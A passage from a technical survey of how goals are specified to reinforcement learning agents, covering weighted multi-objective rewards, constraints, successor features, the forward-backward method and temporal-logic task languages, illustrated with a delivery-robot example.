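One of the first two always has a weighted score of at least 5, so the back passage never wins. If it scored (6, 6), it would win for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Yang and colleagues' method aims only at outcomes that are best for some weights, and they call the set of these outcomes the *convex coverage set*. The back passage is outside this set because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front.

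A user who needs scores of at least 3 for both speed and quiet on every run therefore can't ask for this with weights, even though the robot knows a route that meets the requirement. A tiny change in the weights can also change the robot's behavior abruptly. With 0.51 on speed the robot takes the corridor, and with 0.49 it takes the long way, so its speed score drops from 10 to 0. A weight of 0.55 on quiet produces the quietest trip rather than one slightly quieter than average.

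### Randomised policies

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that linear scalarization is underrated. They prove that if policies may choose actions at random, the set of average returns they can achieve is convex, meaning that any point on the line between two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Every outcome on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some reward weights.

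In the robot's case, a policy that flips a coin between the corridor and the long way averages (5, 5), which is better than the back passage on both scores. The back passage is therefore not on the Pareto front of average scores, and weights correctly exclude it.

But the coin flip is still hard to request. With equal weights, the corridor, the long way and every mixture of the two score 5, so training may return any of them. With any other weights, it returns one of the two pure routes. Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world of two states and two actions. From the first state, its four deterministic policies earn (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). A weight on the first objective below 1/6 selects the first policy, one between 1/6 and 1/2 the second, and one above 1/2 the last. The third is never selected, because a mixture of the second and the last averages (10,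 4.5). The mixtures on the front are optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and hitting those values exactly is numerically hopeless.

They fix this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to the entropy of the policy's action probabilities times a constant α. If the robot makes a single choice among its routes, the best policy then takes each route with probability proportional to $e^{(w \cdot r)/\alpha}$. With α = 2 and equal weights, it takes the corridor and the long way 38% of the time each and the back passage 23%. If the weight on speed rises to 0.6, the corridor's share rises to 58% and the others fall to 21% each, so the average outcome now changes smoothly with the weights.

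With the bonus, the robot averages only about (4.8, 4.8) at equal weights instead of (5, 5). In simulated walking and running tasks, Lu and colleagues' method did better than versions of the two earlier algorithms and varied less between training runs. But in the one task where they compared different bonuses, the largest one lowered the final result.

### Averages and single runs

The coin flip meets the requirement "at least 3 for both speed and quiet" on average but breaks it on every trip, because each trip earns either (10, 0) or (0, 10). Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user cares about the average or about each trip. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) contrasts a company that processes thousands of videos a day, and so cares about average power use and speed, with a patient who will have a treatment only once.

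A function $u$ of the scores represents a user's preferences. One can apply it to the average outcome, $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, or to each run and then average the results, $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls these *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*. They are equal when $u$ is a weighted sum but can differ greatly for other functions. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50% higher than another on both objectives, yet its combined score is zero on every run.

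The robot's routes show the same conflict. The last column is the policy that flips a coin between the corridor and the long way.

| Rule | Corridor | Long way | Back passage | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Product of the average scores | 0 | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Average of each run's product | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Lower of the average scores | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of each run's lower score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

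The rules applied to single runs lead to the back passage, and those applied to averages lead to the coin flip. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same structure. In it, weights lead to one of two extreme actions, the per-run rule leads to a balanced one, and the average rule leads to an even mixture of the extremes.

Per-run rules are harder to train, because the best action can depend on what has happened so far. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can repeatedly choose between a point for one objective and a point for another. If it wants to raise the lower total, it has to know which one is lower. Kim and colleagues add the running totals to the state and give each action a reward equal to the change it makes in $u$:

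$$\tilde r_t = u(R_t + r_t) - u(R_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the total before the step. These changes add up to $u$ of the final total, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise that value. A robot that has collected (5, 0) halfway through a trip can then determine that it needs quiet in the second half.

Several time scales may matter at once. Mertens and colleagues consider a company that assigns workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day is dangerous, and so are smaller doses that add up over a month or years. They argue that existing methods optimise for only one time scale at a time.

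### Other ways to use the same numbers

A designer can also keep the weight vector as the input and replace the weighted sum with another function. The *weighted Chebyshev* rule starts from an ideal outcome, here (10, 10), multiplies each objective's shortfall by its weight, and minimises the largest result. With equal weights on single runs, the corridor and the long way score 5 and the back passage scores 3, so the robot takes the back passage. It does so whenever the weight on speed is between 0.375 and 0.625. When the rule is applied to averages, the coin flip has the lowest score, at 2.5. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule to explore trade-offs systematically. Their guarantee covers *Pareto-stationary* solutions, where no small change would improve every objective at once.

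The input (0.5, 0.5) thus stands for different ends under the two rules, and the user can't tell from the numbers which rule the training used. The Chebyshev rule also doesn't express the user's threshold. If the back passage scored only (2, 2), its weighted shortfall would be 4, which is still less than 5, so the robot would take it even though it fails the requirement of 3.

A *lexicographic* order gives one objective strict priority and uses the others only to break ties. A large weight can often imitate this, but how large it must be depends on the environment, so no fixed weights reproduce the order everywhere. Suppose a new route scores 10 for speed and 9.9 for quiet, while the long way scores 0 and 10. A user who puts quiet strictly first wants the long way, but a weighted sum selects it only if quiet counts more than 100 times as much as speed. In a building where the speed scores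 are the same but the quiet scores differ by only 0.01, the factor has to exceed 1,000.

### Constraints as weights

A user might also want the fastest deliveries that keep quiet at an average of at least 3. The best policy takes the corridor 70% of the time and the long way 30%, for an average of (7, 3). The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a term with a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

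$$\text{speed} + \lambda\,(\text{quiet} - 3)$$

The multiplier sets how heavily the reward weights quiet. The robot always takes the corridor when the multiplier is below 1 and always takes the long way when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two routes earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the right mixture from the others.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that fixed reward weights can fail to reliably produce the required behavior even in a simple task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and the rest at the base. Each region's reward is weighted by a multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and may neglect a region. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the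 other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy is optimal, so the multipliers don't single out one that meets the requirements.

Their solution is to change the weights while the agent is acting. They train a policy on many values of the multipliers, just as one would train any weight-conditioned policy. Afterwards a simple rule raises a multiplier when its constraint is behind and lowers it when it is ahead:

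$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(\text{quiet on the last trip} - 3)\bigr)$$

With a step size η of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the robot takes the corridor four times while λ climbs to 1.2. It then takes the long way once, and λ drops to 0.5. In the long run, it takes the corridor on 7 trips out of 10. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constraints hold in the long-run average with probability 1, and that the main reward comes close to the best possible if the step size is small. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

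With this method, the user enters how much quiet is required, and the program works out the weights. The user can change that amount without retraining, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also has the algorithm search for the weights when the goal is to raise the lowest score. For the robot, the search ends at equal weights, where the routes tie.

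The guarantee applies only to averages, though, and none of the robot's first four trips earns any reward for quiet. To stay within a limit on each run, a policy needs its remaining allowance as an input. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that adds this allowance to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance falls below zero, so that the limit holds on practically every run. The paper's own method uses a bounded penalty, which is less strict but makes it possible to prove a bound on the total violation.

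### Language models with weights

A language model can take as input weights that determine how much each of several qualities of its answers matters. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier, related policy that chooses the next move in a restaurant-booking dialogue but doesn't write the text. Its objectives were to complete the booking and to keep the conversation short. Over 5,000 dialogues with random weights, the policy had an average utility of 2.65, against 2.38 for the network trained with the standard update. Its success rate rose as users put more weight on success, while the success rates of policies trained for a single objective didn't change.

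Two methods from 2024 let users set reward weights for a language model. Conditional Language Policy fine-tunes a model on many sampled weightings of several reward models, which are networks that score answers. The weights determine how the model combines several learned sets of parameters. Rewards-in-Context instead trains a model on prompts that include the scores each answer received. After training, a formula converts the user's weights into scores to request in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context is therefore a return-target method whose users specify weights.

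Fine-tuning with reward models usually also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour. For given weights, the ideal result is

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{(w \cdot r(y))/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability of answer $y$ and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the formula for the robot with a randomness bonus, except that the original model's habits now count too. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a thorough answer, a brief one or a balanced one, and these score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for detail and brevity. With β = 2 and equal weights, 77% of the answers are still one of the two extremes. The average changes smoothly with the weights, but someone who asks one question gets one answer, and no weights make the balanced answer the most likely. It can only come out on top if the original model already favoured it.

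### Objectives missing from the vector

A user who wants the robot to save battery has no weight to raise, because training scored only speed and quiet. Suppose the long way has two variants that both score (0, 10), one using 5% of the battery and the other 20%. Their weighted sums are equal for every $w$, so no choice of weights can favor the variant that uses less battery. The exception is when battery use happens to be a weighted sum of the existing scores, for example if it rises by 3 percentage points with each point of speed. A negative weight on speed then rewards saving battery, although policies trained only on positive weights have had no training with negative ones. The next section covers weights over a larger set of learned features, where such coincidences are more likely.

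The same applies to language models. If the reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness, no combination of the two weights can specify shorter answers. The user can ask for brevity in ordinary words, but that request uses a different goal format.

Yang and colleagues tested how well an agent can find the weights behind an unfamiliar reward when it sees only the total score. They made five variants of the Mario game, each rewarding just one of the five known objectives, and the agent searched for the best weights over 100 episodes. It put the largest weight on the right objective in three of the five. In the variant that rewarded defeating enemies, it put 0.39 on coins and 0.23 on enemies. When given the original game's score, it put 0.37 on moving forward and 0.23 on time. A search like this always returns some weights, even when no weights fit the reward well.

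Adding an objective requires a larger input and more training, but it can also let users select outcomes that were possible before but that no weights could select. Suppose the designer adds a third score that is −1 for any route across the carpet. If a user puts 1 on speed, 0 on quiet and $c$ on the carpet score, the corridor totals $10 - c$, the back passage 4 and the long way 0. For any $c$ above 6, the robot takes the back passage, which no weights on speed and quiet alone could select. The carpet weight is only a penalty, so a high enough speed score can outweigh it. If a faster corridor scored 20 for speed, the robot would cross the carpet again at $c = 7$.

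## Successor-feature weights

The reward weights in the last section can only trade off objectives that a designer scored before training, so a user who wanted the robot to save battery had no weight to raise. One way around this is to weight *features* instead. A feature is any number that describes a step, such as how fast the wheels turn or whether the robot is on the carpet, and it needn't be something anyone wants more or less of. With enough features, some weighted combination may match a reward that nobody thought of during training.

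### Separating what happens from what it is worth

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are a weighted sum of the features of each step:

$$r(s, a, s') = \phi(s, a, s') \cdot w$$

Here φ lists the features of the step from s to s′, and w lists their weights. Let $Q^\pi(s, a)$ be the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. Substituting the weighted sum for each reward gives

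$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \dots] = \mathbb{E}[\phi_1 + \gamma\, \phi_2 + \dots] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s, a) \cdot w.$$

The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining part, $\psi^\pi$, holds the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. Suppose a robot entering the corridor can expect 8 discounted steps on the carpet and 3 units of noise, so ψ = (8, 3). For a user who only dislikes carpet, w is (−1, 0) and the corridor is worth −8. For a user who only dislikes noise, w is (0, −1) and it is worth −3. Both values use the same ψ, so the robot doesn't have to drive down the corridor again to calculate them.

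Barreto and colleagues compare a change in w to an animal wanting water at one time and food at another, or to a factory's products changing in price. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn ψ by treating the features as rewards.

### Reusing old policies

Successor features show how well an existing policy would do under new weights, but not which policy would be best. *Generalised policy improvement* goes a step further. In each state, it checks every action under every policy the robot already has, and takes the action with the highest value:

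$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s, a)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy from every state. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, it falls short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99.

For example, suppose the delivery robot has learned only the fastest policy, which takes the corridor, and the quietest, which takes the long way. Suppose also that the back passage scores (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), so with equal weights it is worth 6 and the other routes are worth 5. If one turn at the junction commits the robot to the back passage, that turn is worth 6 under either old policy, and the robot takes it although neither old policy would. But if the passage has a second turn, where both old policies would double back and finish with a score of 4, the first turn is worth only 4. The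 robot then stays with a route worth 5, because the method evaluates only one action beyond what the old policies do.

*Universal successor features*, a method from 2019, use a single network ψ(s, a, w) trained on many weight vectors. The policy for weights w takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w) · w, so w is the goal input. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) explains that this removes the search over old policies but requires the network to generalise to weights that training didn't cover.

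### Finding the weights for a new reward

The user doesn't have to choose the weights by hand. It is enough to give a reward for each of a sample of recorded steps, and a program then finds the weights that fit them best:

$$w = \arg\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \phi \cdot w)^2\big]$$

The features might include wheel speed and turning rate, with each step using battery in proportion to 2 × speed + 1 × turning. If the recordings include battery readings, the program can fit the weights (−2, −1) without anyone knowing the formula. "Use as little battery as possible" then becomes a valid request without retraining, even if nobody planned for it.

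When no weights match the reward exactly, the result is the reward's *projection* onto the span of the features, meaning the closest reward that a weighted sum of the features can produce.

In a simple example, a hall has four cells, one of them carpeted, and a robot's only feature is 1 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. The user asks for a penalty of 1 on the carpet. If the four cells are equally common in the sample, the best single weight is their average reward, −0.25, so every cell in the hall gets a penalty of 0.25. The robot can cross the hall over the carpeted cell or go around the carpet over the three bare cells.

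| Path | Penalty the user asked for | Penalty after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Over the one carpeted cell | 1 | 0.25 |
| Over the three bare cells | 0 | 0.75 |

The request to avoid the carpet has made the carpeted path the better one. Changing the sample doesn't help. If the carpeted cell made up only a tenth of the sample, each cell would carry a penalty of 0.1, and the path with fewer cells would still score higher.

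Better training doesn't help either, because a policy that follows its goal input perfectly will cross the carpet every time. Di Ventura and colleagues prove an error bound with two terms. The first depends on how well the network has learned the successor features. The second is proportional to the largest gap between the requested reward and its projection. That gap is 0.75 in the hall, however well the network learns.

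Adding features reduces the gap but may not correct the behaviour. If a second feature marks both the carpeted cell and one bare neighbour, the fitted penalty is 0.5 on each of these two cells and zero on the others, so the two paths tie. The penalty becomes exact only with a feature that separates the carpeted cell from its neighbour.

Unlike most failures to follow a goal, this one can be detected before the robot moves, by comparing the requested rewards with the fitted ones. In the hall, the fit leaves 75% of the squared penalty unexplained with one feature and 50% with two. A poor fit doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, but it is a reason to warn the user.

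### Which ends lie in the span

The span can be as small as one reward or as large as the set of all Markov rewards. In the world with 10 states and 4 actions, a designer could give each combination of state, action and next state its own feature, and these 400 features could express every Markov reward. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so it can't have a feature for every combination. Real systems therefore use a limited number of features and cannot express every Markov reward.

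For the delivery robot, a different trade-off between speed and quiet is in the span if both are features or combinations of features. The mail room and the carpet are in the span if some combination of features singles them out. The threshold request is outside the span, for the same reason that no weights on speed and quiet could select the original back passage.

Even with all 400 features, no weighting can express "get a signature at reception before going to the office." Each feature describes a single step, so it can't depend on whether the robot stopped at reception earlier. As with any Markov reward, the state would have to record the signature.

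### The forward-backward method

In the methods described so far, a designer chooses the features or a separate training stage learns them. Di Ventura and colleagues call this problem "the curse of φ", because the features determine which rewards the policy can follow, but the features' own training doesn't ensure that they suit the policy. The *forward-backward method* learns the features and the policies together from recordings without rewards.

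It starts from a prediction of where a policy will go. Let $M^\pi(s, a, s')$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s and then follows π. The value of any reward that depends only on the state is the sum of these visits times the reward at each state. With many states there are too many visit counts to store, so the method approximates them with two networks, F and B, that each output a short vector:

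$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the data. Multiplying by the reward and summing over all states gives

$$Q(s, a) \approx F(s, a, z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}[B(s)\, r(s)].$$

The user's reward becomes the vector $z_r$, an average of B(s) over sample states, weighted by the reward in each state. Given a vector z, the policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. During training, the program draws many vectors z and adjusts F and B until the visits predicted from one state agree with those predicted from the next.

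Di Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem that the policy is the best one for every reward if the approximation is exact. But exactness requires long vectors, so the theorem doesn't remove the span problem. In the world with 10 states, if the robot can stand still, the best policies would include one for standing still in each state. The predicted visits for these policies are ten lists with a single non-zero entry each, and vectors of fewer than ten numbers can't produce ten independent lists.

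Di Ventura and colleagues measured the trade-off in a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where they could compute every error exactly. Universal successor features lost accuracy because the rewards didn't fit the features, and this loss disappeared as the number of features grew. The forward-backward method had no such loss, but the inexact product of F and B caused most of its error, which shrank as the vectors gained dimensions. The two methods had similar total errors.

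Some failures of the forward-backward method come from training. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed all leftward moves from maze recordings. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither of two targets. A version that lowers its estimates for moves absent from the data reached both. Noise can also corrupt the goal input. When Jeen gave the backward network B noisy observations, the method misidentified the task.

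### What the projection assumes about the user

In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) examines what is lost when a reward is compressed into a short vector z. Many rewards share the same z and so have to share one policy. Ollivier proves that the policy with the best average result over these rewards is the one optimal for their mean. He also shows that the usual projection computes this mean correctly if rewards are *white noise*, meaning that the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other.

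In the hall, a penalty of 1 on any one of the four cells produces the same z. The projection is a sensible guess for a user who knows only that one cell has a carpet, because each cell then has an expected penalty of 0.25 and crossing one cell has a lower expected penalty than crossing three. But this user knew which cell had the carpet, and the goal input could not represent that information.

Ollivier also works out the best single feature for a robot that can reach any state and stay there, when the discount factor is close to 1. The feature is zero everywhere except in two states, and the resulting policy goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward. Suppose the rewards in ten rooms are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy earns 0.56 per step on average, compared with 0 for always going to the same room and 1.54 for always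 going to the best of the ten. It does not respond to a reward placed in any of the other eight rooms.

This is optimal on average, and Ollivier takes it as a sign that such random rewards don't resemble the tasks people care about. He suggests training on a mixture of rewards, including some that are zero except at a few target states. For tasks that only involve reaching a state, he thinks the state itself is a better goal input.

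Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, looks for the best features when there are more of them. He considers three kinds of random task: reaching a random state, a random reward in every state, and a few rewards scattered over random states. The same features turn out to be best for all three. If the environment involves no chance and γ is close to 1, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

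$$\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^{*}, \qquad \Delta = I - \gamma P,$$

where P gives the probabilities of the next step under a reference policy. The inverse $\Delta^{-1}$ adds up the predicted steps into the future, and the star marks its adjoint, which roughly reverses the direction of time. An eigenfunction is a pattern over states that the operator only rescales, and the leading ones are those it enlarges most.

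For a γ close to 1, these patterns carry long-range information about the reward, such as whether it lies in the east or the west wing. A small set of them would probably represent a single carpeted cell badly. The proof assumes that new policies stay close to the reference policy, and the paper gives no algorithm for learning the features. But it helps explain why the forward-backward method and a related set of features did best on average in an earlier comparison, since both come close to the theoretical optimum.

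### Nonlinear reward encodings

*Functional reward encodings*, a 2024 method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, use a transformer instead of a weighted average to turn a reward into a vector. The transformer reads a set of sample states with their rewards, in any order, and outputs a vector z. It first learns to compress three kinds of reward: reaching a state, weighted sums of state variables, and the outputs of random neural networks. A policy then trains on many such rewards with z as its input.

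This encoder could give unrelated vectors to a carpet in the first cell and a carpet in the second cell, which a single "hall" feature cannot do. But z is still short, so different rewards may get the same or nearly the same vector. The policy also trains only on the three kinds of reward the designer chose, and Ollivier notes that it is unclear how much performance depends on this choice. The encoder takes pairs of a state and a reward, so it can't receive a reward that depends on history.

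Another approach, also from 2024, applies the linear method twice. The first vector gives a rough description of the reward, and the features for the second depend on the first. Suppose a building has ten halls of four cells each, and only one hall contains a penalty. A linear method needs 40 features to locate a penalty in any cell exactly. A two-stage method can find the hall with 10 numbers and then the cell with 4 more. According to Ollivier, two stages are enough to remove the limit on which rewards the vector can distinguish.

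### Humanoids that accept rewards, poses and demonstrations

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, used the forward-backward method to train Meta Motivo, a policy for a simulated human body with 24 parts. Users can specify an end in three ways, and each becomes a vector of the same kind:

- For a reward, they supply sample states $s_i$ with their rewards, and z is the average of $r(s_i)B(s_i)$.
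- For a pose to reach, z is B(s), where s is the target state.
- For a demonstration, z is the average of $B(s_i)$ over the recorded states.

Poses and demonstrations are special cases of reward functions. A pose corresponds to a reward at one state, and a demonstration to an equal reward at every recorded state. This single format therefore covers both the target states and the weighted objectives of the earlier sections.

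The average also discards the order of the movements in a demonstration. A recording of a wave followed by a crouch has almost the same average as one of a crouch followed by a wave, so the two recordings lead to almost the same behaviour. To reproduce the order, a program has to change z during the motion.

A reward for moving forward at 2 metres per second doesn't specify whether to run, hop or crawl. Meta Motivo uses recordings of human movement to guide that choice. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the states the policy visits from those in the recordings, and the policy is rewarded when the network can't tell them apart. The policy therefore learns to move like a human by default. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that without this training, the forward-backward method tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks of interest, at least when the data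 cover the environment poorly.

In tests, Meta Motivo was competitive overall with methods trained for a single task at tracking motions, reaching poses and maximising rewards. It also did better than other policies trained without rewards and than planners that use a learned model. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1. The robot also performed all three kinds of task without further training, and it could adapt to a new situation after a short search for a better z. To prepare the policy for the real world, its developers varied the simulated physics during training and let the policy use its recent history.

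A person can't write any of these vectors by hand. Somebody who wants a robot to "walk as if tired" first has to find a recording or write a reward. *OMG* (2026) describes both systems as working close to the level of individual movements, and adds a model that turns speech, audio or human motion into a reference for the robot to follow. In *METATRON*, Tessler, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead use short programs that send the humanoid policy a new geometric sketch at every control step. Coding agents write and refine these programs while the policy stays unchanged.

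### Which vectors to train on

A policy with vectors of 100 numbers can't practise on every possible z, so designers usually draw them at random, with every direction equally likely. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why this works poorly. For each policy, they consider the vector of discounted feature totals that it collects. Policies differ in only a few directions, because the environment limits what a body can do, and a random z mostly points in other directions. On average, the variance in return between policies is

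$$\frac{1}{d}\,(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d),$$

where d is the length of the vector and the λs measure how much policies differ in each direction. If the λs add up to 10, the variance is 1 for d = 10 but only 0.1 for d = 100. Good and bad policies then earn nearly the same return, and the difference gets lost in the noise of training.

Bendib and colleagues instead take a random stretch of a recording, add up its discounted features and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector z rewards roughly what the robot did in that stretch. Across several environments and methods, this improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average. Meta Motivo already drew some of its training vectors from recordings, along with some from target states and some at random. Bendib and colleagues note that benchmark tasks typically reward physically plausible movements like those in the data, which suits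 their method. The method might help less, or even hurt performance, on requests unlike anything in the recordings.

### When the environment changes

Successor features predict what will happen under the physics of the training environment. If the corridor floor is wet, a robot predicted to spend 8 steps on the carpet may skid and spend 12 there. The user's weights then multiply a wrong prediction, even though the weights themselves are still correct.

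Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, add a second vector p, which describes how the environment behaves. A floor that acts 70% like a dry one and 30% like a wet one has p = (0.7, 0.3). The value of an action becomes

$$Q = p^{\top}\, \tau(s, a, z, q)\, w,$$

where τ is a table of predictions for a known policy z under known physics q. When p differs from q, the formula is exact only for the first step, because the later steps still follow the old physics. Nikulski and colleagues prove a bound in which the resulting error grows with the distance between p and q and vanishes when they match.

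On a small grid benchmark with unseen combinations of reward and physics, the method that uses p, a vector describing the physics, reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. Training it only on varying rewards gave 86.8%, and training it only on varying physics gave 91.3%, so most of the gain came from training with different physics. The vector p makes it more likely that the same weights will lead to the intended behaviour on a wet floor, but it doesn't let the user ask for anything new, and someone still has to measure or estimate p for the new floor.

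## Temporal logic and other formal task languages

Successor-feature weights couldn't ask the delivery robot to get a signature at reception before going to the office, because each feature describes a single step. A logical formula can describe a whole run. *Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, builds formulas from *atomic propositions*, statements such as "the robot is in the office" that are true or false at each step. A *labelling function* reports which of them hold at each step. Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with four operators for time:

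- F p: p is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- G p: p is true from now on ("always").
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before it ("until").

The request "eventually the office, never the carpet, and the post room first" becomes

$$F\,\text{office} \ \wedge\ G\,\neg\text{carpet} \ \wedge\ (\neg\text{office}\ U\ \text{post}).$$

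LTL can also express tasks that never end. The formula G F reception ∧ G F post requires a robot to keep returning to both rooms forever. The cleaning task that no Markov reward can express also has a short LTL formula, (vacuum ∧ X dust) ∨ (dust ∧ X vacuum).

### The automaton as memory

A program can translate any LTL formula into an *automaton*, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The office formula needs four:

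| Automaton state | Robot enters the post room | Robot enters the office | Robot touches the carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Post room visited | Failed | Failed |
| Post room visited | No change | Delivered | Failed |
| Delivered | No change | No change | Failed |
| Failed | No change | No change | No change |

The automaton used here, a *Büchi automaton*, accepts any run that visits an accepting state infinitely often. "Delivered" is the only accepting state, so the robot has to reach it and stay off the carpet from then on.

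When the robot is at the office door, its position alone doesn't determine whether it should go in. Going in breaks the rule if the automaton state is "start", but completes the delivery if it is "post room visited". A policy π(a | s, q) that also receives the automaton state q needs no other memory. The reward can be 1 for every step in an accepting state, which is Markov because q is part of the state. With 10 locations there are 40 combinations of location and automaton state, but a program doesn't have to list them because it can update q after each step.

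The automaton also detects failure. Its state changes to "failed" when the robot crosses the carpet, whereas when the robot with only a destination input did so, its log recorded a success.

### Policies that accept new formulas

A policy that receives only the number of an automaton state can follow just one formula, because state 2 means something else in another automaton. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) instead gave the policy the formula itself. A network encodes the formula's structure, and after each step a program rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be satisfied. Once the robot has visited the post room, for example, the formula shrinks to F office ∧ G ¬carpet. They tested the policy on sets of up to about $10^{39}$ tasks.

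This approach gives a reward when no part of the task remains, so it can't handle tasks that never end. The office formula is one of these, because "never the carpet" still applies after the delivery. A user can make the task finite by writing ¬carpet U office, which bans the carpet only until the agent reaches the office.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, let the automaton do more of the work. A search through it finds the paths that lead to an accepting state and back to it again. Each path becomes a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid:

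1. Reach the post room, avoiding the office and the carpet.
2. Reach the office, avoiding the carpet.
3. Stay off the carpet from then on.

The policy trains on random sequences of this kind and never sees a formula. When a formula allows several paths, the program picks the one with the highest estimated value. If either of two zones would satisfy the formula but one is near a forbidden area, the robot can choose the safer zone.

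Jackermeier and Abate discount every step, so the policy again prefers speed by default. Suppose a 20-step route skids onto the carpet in 5% of trips, while a 100-step route never does. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for every step after delivery, the expected return is about 78 for the first route and 37 for the second. The robot takes the risky route even though the formula requires that it never touch the carpet. Jackermeier and Abate accept some loss of reliability in exchange for speed, and note that discounting only the visits to accepting states would prioritize reliability.

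Two later systems changed the input. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) present GenZ-LTL, which gives the policy only the current step of the sequence. It treats avoidance as a hard constraint, learning to predict the worst future violation from each state and weighting that prediction with a state-dependent multiplier. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) present StructLTL, which keeps the whole sequence but writes each step as a short logical condition. With four propositions a, b, c and d, DeepLTL would list the combinations {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, whereas StructLTL's input is a ∧ ¬c.

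### Tests on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues tested these policies in a small grid of letters and in a simulation where a robot drives between coloured zones. The table shows the results for their more complex formulas and for endless tasks. Ranges span the results for individual formulas, and single figures are averages.

| Test | Measure | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
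| Complex formulas, letters | Success | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| | Violation | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Complex formulas, zones | Success | 3–36% | 87% | 98% |
| | Violation | 1–49% | 3% | 1% |
| Endless tasks, letters | Violation | not applicable | 4–9% | 0% |
| Endless tasks, zones | Violation | not applicable | 13–39% | 3–7% |

Most policies do worse on longer sequences because they were trained only on short ones. When Guo and colleagues tested chains of up to 12 places to visit, DeepLTL's success rate fell faster than GenZ-LTL's. GenZ-LTL receives one step at a time, so its input doesn't depend on the length of the chain. StructLTL trained on sequences of at most two steps and still had high success rates on random chains of up to 12.

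**New conditions.** GenZ-LTL trains on single steps sampled from the whole space of things to reach and avoid, so an unseen formula is mostly a new arrangement of familiar steps. Jackermeier and colleagues ran a stricter test in a simulated warehouse, where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. The robot trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions and was tested on conditions that joined three, such as "in region A, holding a crate and a vase". StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%.

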